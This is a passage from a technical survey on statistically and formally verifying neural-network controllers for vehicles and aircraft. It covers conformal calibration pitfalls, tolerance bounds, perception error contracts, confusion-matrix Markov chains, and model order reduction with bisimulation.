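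Geng and colleagues treat 95 per cent as the minimum precision, and every experiment exceeded it. Precision is the share of verified cells that are safe, but the theorem concerns the chance that all of them are safe. Guaranteeing a precision of 95 per cent would need a separate proof.

### Combining many regions

The pendulum task has 64 calibration regions, the mountain car 72 and the cartpole 625. To combine the regions, the proof for several students takes the union of the events "the tube for region *i* contains all its runs". The probability of this union is the chance that at least one tube contains all its region's runs, but a verdict about the whole starting set requires every tube to do so.

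The proof of Theorem 3 instead relies on the regions being independent. Independence makes the problem worse, because the probabilities multiply. Even if each region's tube had exactly a 95 per cent chance of containing all its runs, the chance that all 64 pendulum tubes did so would be 0.95⁶⁴, or 3.8 per cent. For the 625 cartpole regions, it would be about 1 in 10¹⁴.

A single random run stays inside the tube with a probability of at least 95 per cent whichever region the vehicle starts in, so combining the regions does not weaken the guarantee. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that calibrating each group separately gives this coverage within every group. A single calibration for the whole starting set could cover one region poorly and still reach 95 per cent overall by covering the others better.

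The guarantee applies to whole regions, but the program gives verdicts on individual cells. The 5 per cent of states left uncovered could completely fill about 31 of the 625 cells in a pendulum region, and the program might still declare those cells safe. Calibrating each of the pendulum's 40,000 cells with 60 runs would take 2.4 million runs.

Users also rely only on the regions that pass, which are not a random selection. If 10 per cent of the starting states in each of 625 regions had large discrepancies and missed the goal, a region would pass the check only when its bound was too small to include those states. With the third largest of 60 errors as the bound, about 5.3 per cent of the regions, or 33, would pass, and in each of those the vehicle would miss the goal from one starting state in ten. The tubes would still contain 99.5 per cent of runs averaged over all 625 regions, because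 the tubes that failed the check would contain every run.

Retraining can introduce a similar bias. When the discrepancy bound is too high, the program trains a new student and calibrates again. If retraining did not improve the student in the example above, each new calibration would still have a 5.3 per cent chance of giving a low bound, and the chance of getting at least one in 20 attempts would be 66 per cent. Angelopoulos and colleagues set a simpler version as an exercise, in which choosing between two models by their error on the calibration data removes the coverage guarantee. The remedy is to choose the student first, calibrate it once on new runs, and accept whatever bound results.

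### Which states the action errors compare

*Bridging Dimensions* compares the controllers' actions in two ways. Definition 4 uses the action each controller takes in its own state, while Algorithm 5 uses the actions both would take in the states that the image controller visits. Whether action inflation works can depend on this choice. Suppose a vehicle at position *x* moves to *x* + *u*, and the student applies *u* = −0.5*x*. Both controllers start at *x* = 1.

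| | Image controller | Student |
|---|---|---|
| First action | −0.40 | −0.50 |
| Next position | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Second action | −0.15 | −0.25 |
| Final position | 0.45 | 0.25 |

Under Definition 4, the actions differ by 0.1 at both steps, so the bound is 0.1. But at 0.60, where the image controller was, the student would have applied −0.30. Algorithm 5 therefore finds a difference of 0.15.

Because POLAR keeps the student's action linked to the state, it computes the next position as 0.5*x*, plus or minus the bound. With a bound of 0.1, the vehicle is between 0.4 and 0.6 after one step and between 0.1 and 0.4 after two. The image controller's vehicle is at 0.45 after two steps, which is outside the range. With a bound of 0.15, the range after two steps is 0.025 to 0.475, which includes 0.45.

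This recursion therefore needs the comparison in Algorithm 5. Comparing the controllers only along the student's run would not be enough, because the image controller may visit other states.

Definition 7 in the paper uses a looser recursion, which combines any state in the set with any action in the widened range. Either comparison is sufficient for this recursion. With a bound of 0.1, it puts the vehicle between 0 and 0.5 after two steps, which includes 0.45. The two definitions are therefore consistent, but a tool that preserves the link between state and action has to use the comparison in Algorithm 5. In both cases, the conclusion applies only to runs on which the measured bound holds.

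### Guaranteeing a share of the starting states

With 60 runs, engineers could prove the claim about the share of states by using the largest error instead of the third largest. The largest error covers less than 95 per cent of the states only if none of the runs starts in the worst 5 per cent. The probability of that is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6 per cent. The engineers could then say, with 95 per cent confidence in the calibration, that the tube contains the runs from at least 95 per cent of the starting states.

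This is called a tolerance bound. Huang and colleagues give the minimum number of runs as

*n* ≥ ln *δ* / ln(1 − *α*),

where *α* is the share of states that may remain uncovered and *δ* is the permitted chance of an unlucky calibration. For 5 per cent each, the minimum is 59. Keeping the third largest error would require 124 runs. The higher bound also makes the sets larger. In an experiment with 100 runs, Huang and colleagues used the second largest error instead of the fifth, which increased the volume of the final set by 27 per cent. With 5,000 runs, the increase was only 3 per cent.

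Raising the confidence takes few extra runs, because the number of runs grows only with the logarithm of 1/*δ*. Setting *δ* to 0.05/625 in each of the 625 cartpole regions gives 95 per cent confidence that the guarantee covers at least 95 per cent of the states in every region. That takes 184 runs per region, or 115,000 in total. The guarantee then holds for all regions at once, including those that pass the check, which removes the selection problem.

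Engineers can also estimate the share of safe states without a student or a tube, by running the real controller and counting failures. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, do this for safe sets computed by a neural network. If *k* of *N* random runs fail, they choose a failure share *ε* for which

Σ (from *i* = 0 to *k*) of C(*N*, *i*) *ε*ⁱ (1 − *ε*)^(*N* − *i*) ≤ *β*,

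where C(*N*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* runs out of *N*. With a confidence of 1 − *β*, at most a share *ε* of the set is unsafe. This is the same binomial sum as in the calibration example. For three vehicles avoiding each other, with nine state variables in total, they found 731 failures in 3,684,118 runs. That shows with 90 per cent confidence that at least 99.979 per cent of the set is safe.

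Lin and Bansal derive the formula from scenario optimisation, a method that replaces infinitely many constraints with a random sample of them. They also prove that split conformal prediction, which calibrates on data kept separate from training, reduces to this approach. With either method, the guarantee therefore covers only a share of states.

### Guaranteeing every starting state

A claim about every state requires a limit on how much behaviour can differ between the samples. A Lipschitz bound would provide one by guaranteeing that moving the starting state by a distance *d* changes the run's discrepancy by at most *K* · *d*. If one state's discrepancy were far above the calibrated bound, nearby states would have to exceed the bound too, so the states that exceed it could not form an arbitrarily small group.

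If a tolerance bound shows that at most 5 per cent of a pendulum region 0.25 units wide in both variables is uncovered, every uncovered state must have a covered state within 0.063 of it. This holds even in a corner, where a state has the fewest neighbours, because a quarter-circle of that radius fills 5 per cent of the square. The worst discrepancy can therefore exceed the calibrated bound by at most 0.063*K*, or 0.126 if *K* is 2. Adding that amount to the tube would cover every starting state, with the same confidence as the tolerance bound.

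The extra amount grows with the number of state variables. In a four-dimensional region of the same width, the corresponding radius is 0.159, so the tube would need an additional 0.317.

Liu and colleagues analyse a related problem, which is how many random runs it takes for every point of a reachable set to lie within a distance *r* of some sampled endpoint. Enlarging the endpoints by *r* then covers the whole set. If *n* is the number of state variables, *L* the Lipschitz constant of the equations of motion, *T* the duration and *R* a measure of the starting set's size, the number of runs grows roughly as

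(e^(*LT*) *R*/*r*)ⁿ.

The exponential factor accounts for neighbouring runs moving apart over time. Liu and colleagues also prove that no estimator based on independent random runs can avoid this growth in the worst case. Their theorem assumes a starting set without sharp corners, so a box would need rounded corners.

| Claim, with 95 per cent confidence | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| At least 95% of starting states | 59 |
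| At least 99% of starting states | 299 |
| At least 99.9% of starting states | 2,995 |
| At least 95% in each of 64 regions | 140 per region |
| At least 95% in each of 625 regions | 184 per region |
| Every state, two state variables | 163,000 |
| Every state, four state variables | 3.4 billion |

*Calculated from the formulas of Huang and colleagues (first five rows, using the largest error) and Liu and colleagues (last two, with evenly drawn starting states, R/r = 10 and LT = 1).*

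The last two figures are sufficient numbers of runs, but many systems would need fewer. Under the same conditions, the hardest systems provably need at least about 210 runs with two state variables and 39,000 with four.

Choosing the starting states adaptively, by searching for runs that extend the set, reduces the number of runs needed, but that number still grows with dimension. In experiments by Liu and colleagues on simulated robot arms, the fitted trends imply that halving the error with random sampling takes about 12 times as many runs for four state variables and 65 times as many for eight. With adaptive sampling, the factors are about 7 and 23.

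For an image controller, the hardest part is obtaining the Lipschitz constant, *K*. It has to cover the camera and the image network as well as the vehicle, and a view can change abruptly when an object emerges from behind another. *Fundamental Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) does not certify such a constant even for its simulated robot arms, which have no cameras. Estimating *K* from the largest change seen between sampled runs would bring back the original problem, because the sample may miss the sharpest change.

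Geng and colleagues propose comparing the two controllers exhaustively, which would avoid sampling. An image generator could provide the missing mapping from states to images, and a verifier could then bound the difference between the student and the combined generator and controller. The bound would hold for every state, but only for images the generator produces.

### Other starting states and other conditions

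The claims are also affected differently when the vehicle is used in ways that the calibration did not sample. Geng and colleagues draw starting states evenly from each region because they value the safety of each state equally. A real vehicle may start in some parts of a region much more often than in others.

If no starting state is more than *c* times as likely in use as in calibration, the chance of leaving the tube rises by at most a factor of *c*. For example, a vehicle whose starting states are spread evenly over only one quarter of the region could leave the tube in up to 20 per cent of runs instead of 5. If it always starts among the uncovered states, it could leave every time. The guarantee still correctly describes the share of states covered in the region, but it no longer gives the probability that the next run is safe.

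Neither the random-run guarantee nor a tolerance bound protects against an adversary who can choose the starting state, because the adversary would pick an uncovered one. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that conformal methods cannot provide this protection without further assumptions. When the inputs vary continuously, any method that guarantees 95 per cent coverage at each input, for every possible distribution, must return an infinitely wide interval at least 95 per cent of the time. By contrast, a claim proven for every state in a set holds wherever in that set the vehicle starts.

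Huang and colleagues measured the effect of such changes on a simulated system with five state variables. One method they tested puts a box around the states observed at each step and calibrates the box's size to a target of 95 per cent coverage.

| Test runs | Calibrated box | Calibrated prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Same distribution as the calibration runs | 97.7% | 100.00% |
| Starting at the corners of the starting set | 73.8% | 99.98% |
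| Different controller | 83.0% | 100.00% |
| Corner starts with extreme constant inputs | 11.3% | 100.00% |

*Share of runs that stayed inside the sets, averaged over 20 calibrations, from Huang and colleagues.*

The paper's own method, in the last column, calibrates the gap between each run and a model's prediction for that run's starting state and inputs. It then adds the gap to a reachable set that covers all permitted starting states and inputs. The resulting sets have about six times the volume of the boxes.

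Trajectory inflation also compares each run with a model's run from the same starting state, but it lacks the same robustness. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, most of the gap comes from random noise, which has the same distribution wherever the run starts. The gap between an image controller and its student is entirely imitation error, which can be small in one part of a region and large in another.

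Changes to the system affect all three claims, including a proof about every state. New lighting, worn tyres or a retrained image controller can alter the discrepancy from any starting point. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) studies one such change, in which engineers use a conformal error bound to redesign a controller. The new controller produces a different distribution of runs, so the bound measured with the old one may no longer hold.

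Calibration runs can also depend on each other, for instance if engineers record them all on one cloudy afternoon. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) shows that under dependence or distribution shift, coverage need not follow the Beta distribution. The 42 per cent chance of an unlucky calibration and the minimum of 59 runs both assume independent runs, so neither figure would be reliable if the runs were dependent.

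## Replacing perception with a model of its errors

The taxiing controller steers using estimates of the aircraft's position and heading. To keep images out of the proof, a verifier can replace the camera and the network that makes these estimates with the true position and heading plus an error.

### From an estimation error to a steering range

If the true state is *s* and the error is *e*, the estimate is *s* + *e*. The verifier needs a description of *e*, which can be a set of possible values or a probability distribution. Either can depend on the state.

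Suppose the network's estimate of the position *p* is wrong by at most 0.5 metres and its heading estimate is exact. The steering rule multiplies the position by −0.74, so the error changes the steering angle by at most 0.74 × 0.5 = 0.37 degrees in either direction:

*φ* = −0.74*p* − 0.44*θ* + *w*, with *w* between −0.37 and 0.37.

For *p* between 2.0 and 2.2 metres and *θ* between 1 and 1.5 degrees, perfect estimates give angles between −2.29 and −1.92 degrees. The error widens this range to between −2.66 and −1.55 degrees. If the verifier keeps the link between state and action, the heading one second later lies between −1.44 and −0.27 degrees, compared with between −1.07 and −0.64 degrees for perfect estimates.

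The proof applies to the real aircraft if the error in every estimate the network makes falls inside the assumed set. This condition replaces the coverage premise for an image generator and is easier to test. An engineer needs only images labelled with the true state, and can compare the network's two estimated values with the two true ones, without measuring how similar two images are or how sensitive the network is to small differences between them.

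The substitution does not directly fit an end-to-end controller, which maps an image straight to a command. Cai and colleagues define their controllers in this general form, although their braking system contains a separate distance estimator. An end-to-end network may well encode the vehicle's position internally, but it does not output an estimate whose error can be measured. One can still measure the error in its command by comparing it with the command of a controller that reads the true state. Geng and colleagues' action discrepancy measures this error, using a small student network as the reference.

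### Working back from the safety requirement

In *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022) use data on the network's errors only to find the centre of the error set. They derive the set's size from the safety requirement, rather than drawing a boundary around the measured errors, and then measure how often the real network's errors stay inside it.

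Consider a vehicle *x* metres from a line that corrects a fifth of its estimated distance at each step:

*x*′ = *x* − 0.2(*x* + *e*) = 0.8*x* − 0.2*e*.

Suppose it must never move further from the line. For positive *x*, it meets this requirement whenever *e* lies between −*x* and 9*x*. At 1 metre from the line, the estimate can be up to 1 metre too low or 9 metres too high. At 10 centimetres, the estimate can be at most 10 centimetres too low.

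Hsieh and colleagues define a ball of permitted estimates for each cell of states. They find its centre by linear regression on recorded estimates, which accounts for the network's typical bias in that cell. An optimiser then finds the estimate nearest the centre that would break the requirement, and the radius is set just below that distance. In the example, if the estimates at 1 metre from the line are on average 0.3 metres too low, the centre is at *e* = −0.3 and the radius is just under 0.7. At 0.2 metres, the same bias already breaks the requirement, so no safe ball exists.

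Hsieh and colleagues tested the method on a simulated electric car in a lane 4 metres wide. LaneNet, a lane-detection network, used colour images of 512 by 256 pixels to estimate the car's distance from the lane's centre and its heading. The cells covered distances up to 1.2 metres and headings up to 15 degrees either way. On the finest of three grids, which had 160 cells, the balls contained more than 90 per cent of LaneNet's estimates in several cells. Near the lane's centre they contained almost none because, as in the example, a car that is already centred can only get worse. This problem disappeared when the car was instead required to stay within a fixed limit. Results remained poor in two corners of the grid, where states are truly unsafe.

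They call the share of estimates inside the ball its precision. With at least 300 images per cell, the true precision is at most 6.2 percentage points below the measured one, with 90 per cent confidence. They warn against reading this as the probability that the car is safe, because the test images may not match the distribution of states and conditions on the road.

### Perception contracts

A ball leaves out many harmless errors. In the example, errors from −*x* to 9*x* are acceptable, but a ball centred on the true value can cover only −*x* to *x*. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) replaces the ball with a logical formula that can describe more complicated shapes.

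A perception contract is a condition on pairs of true states and estimates. Any estimate that meets it must lead to an action that preserves the system's invariant, the property used to prove safety under perfect perception. A solver proves that the vehicle is safe as long as the estimates meet the contract. Engineers test whether the network meets the contract but cannot prove it, because they have no formal description of the images.

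To find a contract, a learning program proposes a decision tree that accepts all the harmless estimates in the training data. The solver searches for an estimate that the tree accepts but that breaks the invariant. If it finds one, the program adds it to the data as a harmful example and learns a new tree.

One of the resulting contracts applies when the car is 0.6 to 1.2 metres left of the lane's centre and pointing slightly towards it. Suppose the car is 0.9 metres out with a heading of 0.13 radians, and the network estimates the heading exactly. The contract then accepts any estimate that puts the car too far out, since the car just steers back harder. It accepts one that puts the car too close to the centre only if the error is below about 16 centimetres. If the network also overestimates the car's inward angle by 4 degrees, the contract rejects even a 10-centimetre error of this kind.

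Astorga and colleagues used 24,144 simulated images of the same lane-keeping task, divided into 40 regions of states. They relaxed the invariant near the lane's centre and found 30 regions in which every training estimate was harmless. They then compared their contracts with the balls of Hsieh and colleagues, using training images from one type of road and test images from three.

| | Balls | Contracts |
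|---|---|---|
| Regions with a result | 40 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| Average time per region | 5.3 s | 93.7 s |
| Harmless training estimates accepted, 30 safe regions | 94.7% | 100% |
| Harmless training estimates accepted, other regions | 50.9% | 100% |
| Precision on test images, 30 safe regions | 96.4% | 99.9% |
| Precision on test images, other regions | 56.8% | 96.4% |

*Averages from Astorga and colleagues, for contracts based on the differences between true and estimated values.*

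Precision here means the share of estimates classified correctly, so rejecting a harmful estimate counts as a success. In the other ten regions, a good contract rejects some of the estimates that LaneNet produced. The network therefore breaks its contract there, and the proof doesn't establish that the car is safe. The proof also has a small gap, because Astorga and colleagues accepted a contract without a strict proof when the solver returned only false counterexamples.

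Contracts can reveal errors that a test drive would miss. On one three-lane road, LaneNet detected only two lanes, so the perception system placed the car in the left-hand lane when it was in the right-hand one. The resulting steering was harmless at low speed but would have broken the invariant at higher speed. A contract that covers the whole range of speeds rejects the estimate even if the car was moving slowly when the camera took the picture.

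Later work extends contracts to aircraft and to more demanding properties. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) analyses two flight systems, with 6 and 12 state variables. One lands on a runway and the other flies through a series of gates. The method refines the contract using both data and the safety requirement, and can identify conditions that may make the system unsafe, such as a low sun. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) also requires a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the target that keeps falling for every estimate the contract allows. This proves that the aircraft converges to its intended path and stays safe. The paper uses these contracts to find the range of lighting and other conditions in which a vision-based landing system remains stable.

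A contract maps the true state to possible estimates, but the vehicle does not know its true state while driving. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) therefore learns the reverse, mapping an estimate to the error it may contain so that the controller can allow for that error. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) computes a contract's preimage, the set of states that could have produced the current estimate, and then corrects the estimate using a risk heuristic. Both methods use the error model while the vehicle is driving, whereas Hsieh and Astorga used such models only for analysis.

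### Error rates as a Markov chain

An error set treats a mistake that happens once in a million images the same as one that happens every second. If the worst error is large but rare, it may be impossible to prove the vehicle safe, even though it almost always is. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) instead use the frequency of each error to calculate the probability of an accident.

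Păsăreanu and colleagues studied an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. Its network, TaxiNet, has 24 layers and takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels. They divided the heading into three classes, ran the network on 11,108 labelled images and counted its answers.

| True heading class | Estimated 0 | Estimated 1 | Estimated 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) |
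| 1 | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 (0%) |
| 2 | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

*Counts from Păsăreanu and colleagues, with each row's percentages in brackets.*

This table, called a confusion matrix, replaces the camera and the network. A similar table covers the distance from the centre line. At each step, the model draws an estimate using the probabilities in the row for the true state, the controller picks an action, and the aircraft moves to a new state. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state. A model checker then computes the probability that the aircraft strays more than 8 metres from the centre line or turns more than 35 degrees away from it.

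The size of this model does not depend on the size of the network or the number of pixels. But its probabilities are only estimates. The network never mistook class 1 for class 2 in the row's 2,101 images, so the chain assigns that mistake zero probability, but the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 700, at 95 per cent confidence. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also compute a confidence interval for the final probability. They draw the position and heading errors independently, which is another simplification because a badly lit image could easily spoil both estimates at once.

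The probability intervals of Peper and colleagues do not fully account for unseen errors, because their algorithm, as published, computes intervals only for errors that occur in a tile's data. For the mountain car, there are 100 images per tile and 11 possible error classes. By the paper's interval formula, an error absent from all 100 images could still have a probability of up to 5.9 per cent.

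### Dividing the state space by error size

Perception errors are rarely the same size everywhere. Suppose the vehicle that corrects a fifth of its estimated distance has a network that is accurate to 0.1 metres within 6 metres of the line, but only to 1 metre further out. If the verifier uses a single bound of 1 metre, the vehicle's reachable set never shrinks to less than 1 metre on either side of the line. If it uses a separate bound for each region, a vehicle that starts 8 metres out is within 6 metres after two steps, and its reachable set then shrinks towards 0.1 metres on either side.

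Waite and colleagues apply this idea to conformal prediction by making the bounds depend on the state. A single conformal bound has to be large enough for the worst region unless runs seldom go there. If more than 5 per cent of runs pass through the outer region and have errors near 1 metre, a 95 per cent bound on the largest error in a run will usually be close to 1 metre.

Computing a separate bound for each region requires more calibration data. One simple method is to record the largest error in each region during each run and use these errors to compute the region's bound. A run can then exceed any of the bounds, so the permitted failure probability must be divided among the regions. For a total of 5 per cent, one region needs at least 19 runs to give a finite bound. Ten regions with 0.5 per cent each need at least 199 runs, and 40 regions need at least 799. With these minimum numbers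 of runs, each bound equals the largest error observed. If few runs visit a region, its bound will be based on very little evidence.

The other methods need more data for the same reason. For Hsieh and colleagues, a finer grid improved precision because a linear fit is more accurate over a small cell and a single bad state no longer limits the radius for a large cell. But at 300 images per cell, 40 cells require 12,000 images and 160 cells require 48,000. Reducing the statistical margin from 6.2 percentage points to 2 would take about 2,900 images per cell, or 460,000 for the finest grid.

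In the waypoint task that Peper and colleagues studied, halving the tile width from 1 unit to 0.5 raised the guaranteed probability of success from 0.036 to 0.9998. Part of this gain comes from rounding the agent's position less coarsely, not from describing the errors better. The 0.9998 figure also does not match the 0.69 to 0.84 guaranteed in the paper's main experiment at the same tile width. At 200 estimates per tile, the finer grid needs 115,200 estimates instead of 28,800.

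### Errors that persist from frame to frame

A Markov chain built from a confusion matrix and the interval model of Peper and colleagues both draw each error independently. This is a weakness because low sun or worn paint can spoil many images in a row. An error set does not have this weakness, as a worked example shows.

Suppose one image in ten has an error of 0.5 metres, always to the same side, and the rest have none. The vehicle again follows *x*′ = 0.8*x* − 0.2*e*, starts on the line and drives for 20 steps, and the road's edge is 0.4 metres away. Seven bad images can push the vehicle at most 0.395 metres off the line, so it takes at least eight to push it off the road. If the errors are independent, about 1 run in 2,400 has eight or more bad images among its 20, and most of those runs are still safe because the bad images are too spread out.

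Now suppose one run in ten takes place in glare, and every image in those runs is bad. The vehicle leaves the road at the eighth step of each of them, so it fails in 1 run in 10, even though the confusion matrix is the same as before.

If *e* can take any value up to 0.5 metres in either direction at every step, the reachable set extends almost 0.5 metres from the line. A verifier could not prove the vehicle safe on this road, but could if the edge were 0.6 metres away. That proof would hold whether the errors persist, alternate or come at random, and Hsieh and colleagues rely on this property. Their system model holds the lighting and road surface fixed throughout a run, while their error set allows any permitted estimate at each step. As with freely varying latents, this freedom can make the analysis too pessimistic for a vehicle that overcorrects.

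Persistence also affects safeguards. Păsăreanu and colleagues add a check that 82.1 per cent of TaxiNet's images pass. If an image fails, the system takes another, and after a set number of failures it stops or switches to a safe mode. If failures were independent, the probability of three in a row would be 0.179³, or 0.6 per cent. But a picture of the same stretch of taxiway taken a moment later will often fail for the same reason as the first. If the later pictures always failed when the first did, the probability would be 17.9 per cent, and the aircraft would stop far more often than the model predicts.

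For the same measured precision, more runs can stay inside the error set when errors persist from one image to the next. If 99 per cent of images give an estimate inside the set, and the exceptions are independent, only 37 per cent of 100-image runs stay inside throughout. If the exceptions all occur together in 1 per cent of the runs, 99 per cent of runs stay inside. In the worst case, every run contains exactly one exception and the proof covers none of them. Precision per image is therefore a poor guide to how many whole runs the proof covers. Calibrating on the largest error in each run avoids this problem, because it requires only the runs to be exchangeable, not the images within them.

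A Markov chain can represent persistent errors if its state includes the condition that causes them. In the glare example, the chain would start in glare with 10 per cent probability, stay there for the whole run, and use a separate confusion matrix for glare. Someone would have to identify the relevant conditions in advance and label the images accordingly. If a tenth of the TaxiNet images showed glare, the rarest heading class would have only about 200 glare images for estimating its error rates.

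## Reducing the number of state dimensions

Most of the vehicles discussed so far have only two to four state variables and are hard to verify because of the images. Other systems are hard to verify even when the controller reads the state directly, because their state has many variables. *Order-Reduction Abstractions for Safety Verification of High-Dimensional Linear Systems*, by Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2016), analyses a component of the International Space Station whose model has 270 state variables. The safety requirement concerns only three quantities calculated from them, called outputs. A much smaller model might reproduce those outputs closely enough for a proof.

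### A smaller model with a proved error

The full model of a linear system has the form

d*x*/d*t* = *Ax* + *Bu*, *y* = *Cx*,

where *x* is the state, *u* the input, *y* the output, and *A*, *B* and *C* are fixed matrices. A reduced model has equations of the same form with fewer state variables, and its own output *y*ᵣ.

Suppose every run of the full model provably has a matching run of the reduced model, with the same input, whose output always stays within *δ* of the full model's. Then the reduced model's reachable outputs, enlarged by *δ*, contain every output of the full model. Geng and colleagues apply the same inflation to their distilled controllers, but they sample the error, whereas this bound holds for every run.

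Shrinking the safe region has the same effect as enlarging the reachable set. Suppose the outputs must satisfy 3*y*₁ − 2*y*₂ ≤ 10, and the reduced model's errors are at most 0.1 in *y*₁ and 0.2 in *y*₂. The errors can change the left-hand side by at most 3 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.7, so the full system is safe if the left-hand side never exceeds 9.3 in the reduced model. If the left-hand side exceeds 10.7 in a run of the reduced model, the matching run of the full system is unsafe.

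### Approximate bisimulation

The theory behind this rule comes from computer science, where two systems are bisimilar if each can match every move of the other and their outputs always agree. In *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems*, Girard and Pappas (2007) argue that exact agreement is too strict for physical systems and limits how far a model can shrink. They instead allow the outputs to differ by up to *δ*.

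An approximate bisimulation between two systems is a set of pairs of states, one from each system. The outputs of each pair differ by at most *δ*, and whenever one system moves, the other can move so that the two new states are also a pair. If every starting state of each system is paired with a starting state of the other, the outputs of matching runs always stay within *δ* of each other.

To prove this without following individual runs, one looks for a bisimulation function. Its value is at least the current difference between the outputs, and it never increases as long as the second system responds suitably to the first. An example comes from Girard and Pappas (2005), in *Approximate Bisimulations for Constrained Linear Systems*:

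d*x*₁/d*t* = −*x*₁ + *u*, with *u* between 0 and 1, and

d*x*₂/d*t* = −*x*₂.

The second system leaves out the input. The gap *d* = *x*₁ − *x*₂ changes at the rate −*d* + *u*, so it cannot grow beyond 1 if it starts at 1 or less. The larger of |*x*₁ − *x*₂| and 1 is therefore a bisimulation function, and the two systems match to within 1.

For larger stable linear systems, a program can search for a suitable function by solving matrix inequalities. Unstable systems are harder because a small mismatch in an unstable part would grow without limit, so the method requires the reduced model to reproduce that part exactly and approximates only the rest.

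### Which variables to drop

Bisimulation measures how good a reduced model is, but an engineer still has to find one. Balanced truncation is a standard way to do this for stable linear systems. It is based on the idea that a state variable matters little if the input barely affects it or if it has little effect on the output.

The method first replaces the state variables with linear combinations of them, chosen so that each new variable is as easy to control through the inputs as it is to observe in the outputs. A single number, the Hankel singular value *σ*, measures both. The engineer keeps the variables with the largest values and deletes the others. The remaining variables usually have no physical meaning, so the engineer has to state the safety requirement in terms of the outputs.

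Take a system with four variables whose Hankel singular values are 1, 0.3, 0.01 and 0.002. Deleting the last two leaves a model with two variables, and the standard error bound is

‖*y* − *y*ᵣ‖₂ ≤ 2 (0.01 + 0.002) ‖*u*‖₂ = 0.024 ‖*u*‖₂.

The double bars with a subscript 2 stand for the square root of a signal's energy, which is the integral of its square over time. The bound assumes that both models start with every state variable at zero.

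The 2.4 per cent bound applies to the error's norm over time, so it does not limit the error at any particular moment. If the input stays at 1 for 100 seconds, ‖*u*‖₂ is 10 and the error's norm can be up to 0.24. A constant error of 0.024 over the 100 seconds has that norm, and so does an error of 2.4 that lasts a hundredth of a second. If the output is 0.5 away from its safety limit, the constant error is harmless, but the brief one could hide an accident.

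Safety therefore needs a bound on the peak error. Tran and colleagues use

peak error ≤ 2 (Σ (2*j* − 1) *σ*ⱼ) × peak input,

where the sum runs over the deleted variables and *j* is a variable's position in the list. In the example, this gives 2 × (5 × 0.01 + 7 × 0.002) = 0.128 for an input that never exceeds 1, more than five times the figure in the energy bound.

The error from the starting state needs a separate bound. Suppose a variable follows d*x*/d*t* = −*x* + 0.02*u* and appears directly in the output. Its Hankel singular value is only 0.01 because the input barely affects it. If the variable starts at zero, an input of at most 1 can't push it beyond 0.02. But if it starts at 3, deleting it makes the output wrong by 3 at the first moment. In 2005, Girard and Pappas pointed out that ordinary model reduction ignores this initial phase and also bounds the wrong kind of error for safety.

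### Bounding the peak error in practice

Tran and colleagues split the error into a part caused by the starting state and a part caused by the input, bound each part, and add the bounds.

In 2004, Zhi Han and Bruce Krogh bounded both parts by simulation. For the starting state, they simulated the full and reduced models from every corner of the starting set. The corners are enough because a linear system's error depends linearly on where it starts, so the error is largest at a corner. But each additional uncertain variable doubles the number of corners, and the space station model has 2²⁷⁰. Tran and colleagues also offer an optimisation method that doesn't need simulations from the corners. It finds a quadratic function that bounds the output error and never increases, much like a bisimulation function.

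A few simulations are enough to bound the error caused by the input, even in large systems. The program applies a brief impulse to each input in turn, records how the two models' outputs differ afterwards, and integrates the size of the difference. For a linear system, this determines the largest error that any bounded input could cause. This bound is much stronger evidence than a random sample of runs, though numerical errors in the simulation could still make it slightly too low. Tran and colleagues suggest adding a percentage to cover these errors, which works if their size is known.

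| System | State variables | Time for the full model | Reduced to | Time with reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helicopter | 28 | 287 s | 10 | 81 s |
| Building | 48 | 893 s | 6 | 44 s |
| Partial differential equation | 84 | over 2 hours | 6 | 402 s |
| Space station component | 270 | over 2 hours | 10 | 85 s |
| Large test model (FOM) | 1,006 | over 2 hours | 10 | 83 s |

*Verification over 20 seconds of motion, from Tran and colleagues. Times with reduction include finding the reduced model and its error bound.*

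All the reduced models in the table rely on simulation for the input error. For the space station, the formula with Hankel singular values would have been useless because it allows an error of 1.7 in each output, while the third output must stay between −0.0005 and 0.0005. With the simulated bound, the total error in that output is at most 0.0003, so the reduced model's output had to stay between −0.0002 and 0.0002, which it did.

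The bisimulation tool that Girard and Pappas developed also gave uneven results. It bounded the error of the ten-variable helicopter model at 160, while the mixed method of Tran and colleagues gave bounds of 0.03 and 0.053 for the two outputs. Tran and colleagues attribute the tool's large bound to badly conditioned matrices in its calculations. For the partial differential equation, reduced to ten variables, the tool gave a usable bound of 0.086.

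### A billion variables without a reduced model

Some linear systems are so regular that a verifier can handle the full model. *Numerical Verification of Affine Systems with up to a Billion Dimensions* (Bak, Tran and Johnson, 2018) studies heat spreading through a block that is warm in one corner. It divides the block into a grid of 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000 points and treats the temperature at each point as a state variable.

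The safety question involves only two quantities in this model: the initial temperature of the warm region, which is between 0.9 and 1.1, and the later temperature at the centre of the block. Because the system is linear and the rest of the block starts at zero, the temperature at the centre at any later time is proportional to the initial temperature of the warm region. One simulation therefore gives the answer for the whole range of initial temperatures.

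In general, the number of simulations is the number of independent uncertain quantities in the starting state or the number of outputs, whichever is smaller. If there are fewer outputs, the program simulates a transposed version of the system, which works backwards from each output to the starting values that affect it. For each simulation to be practical, most entries of the matrix *A* must be zero. In the heat model, each row has about seven nonzero entries, because each point exchanges heat only with its neighbours.

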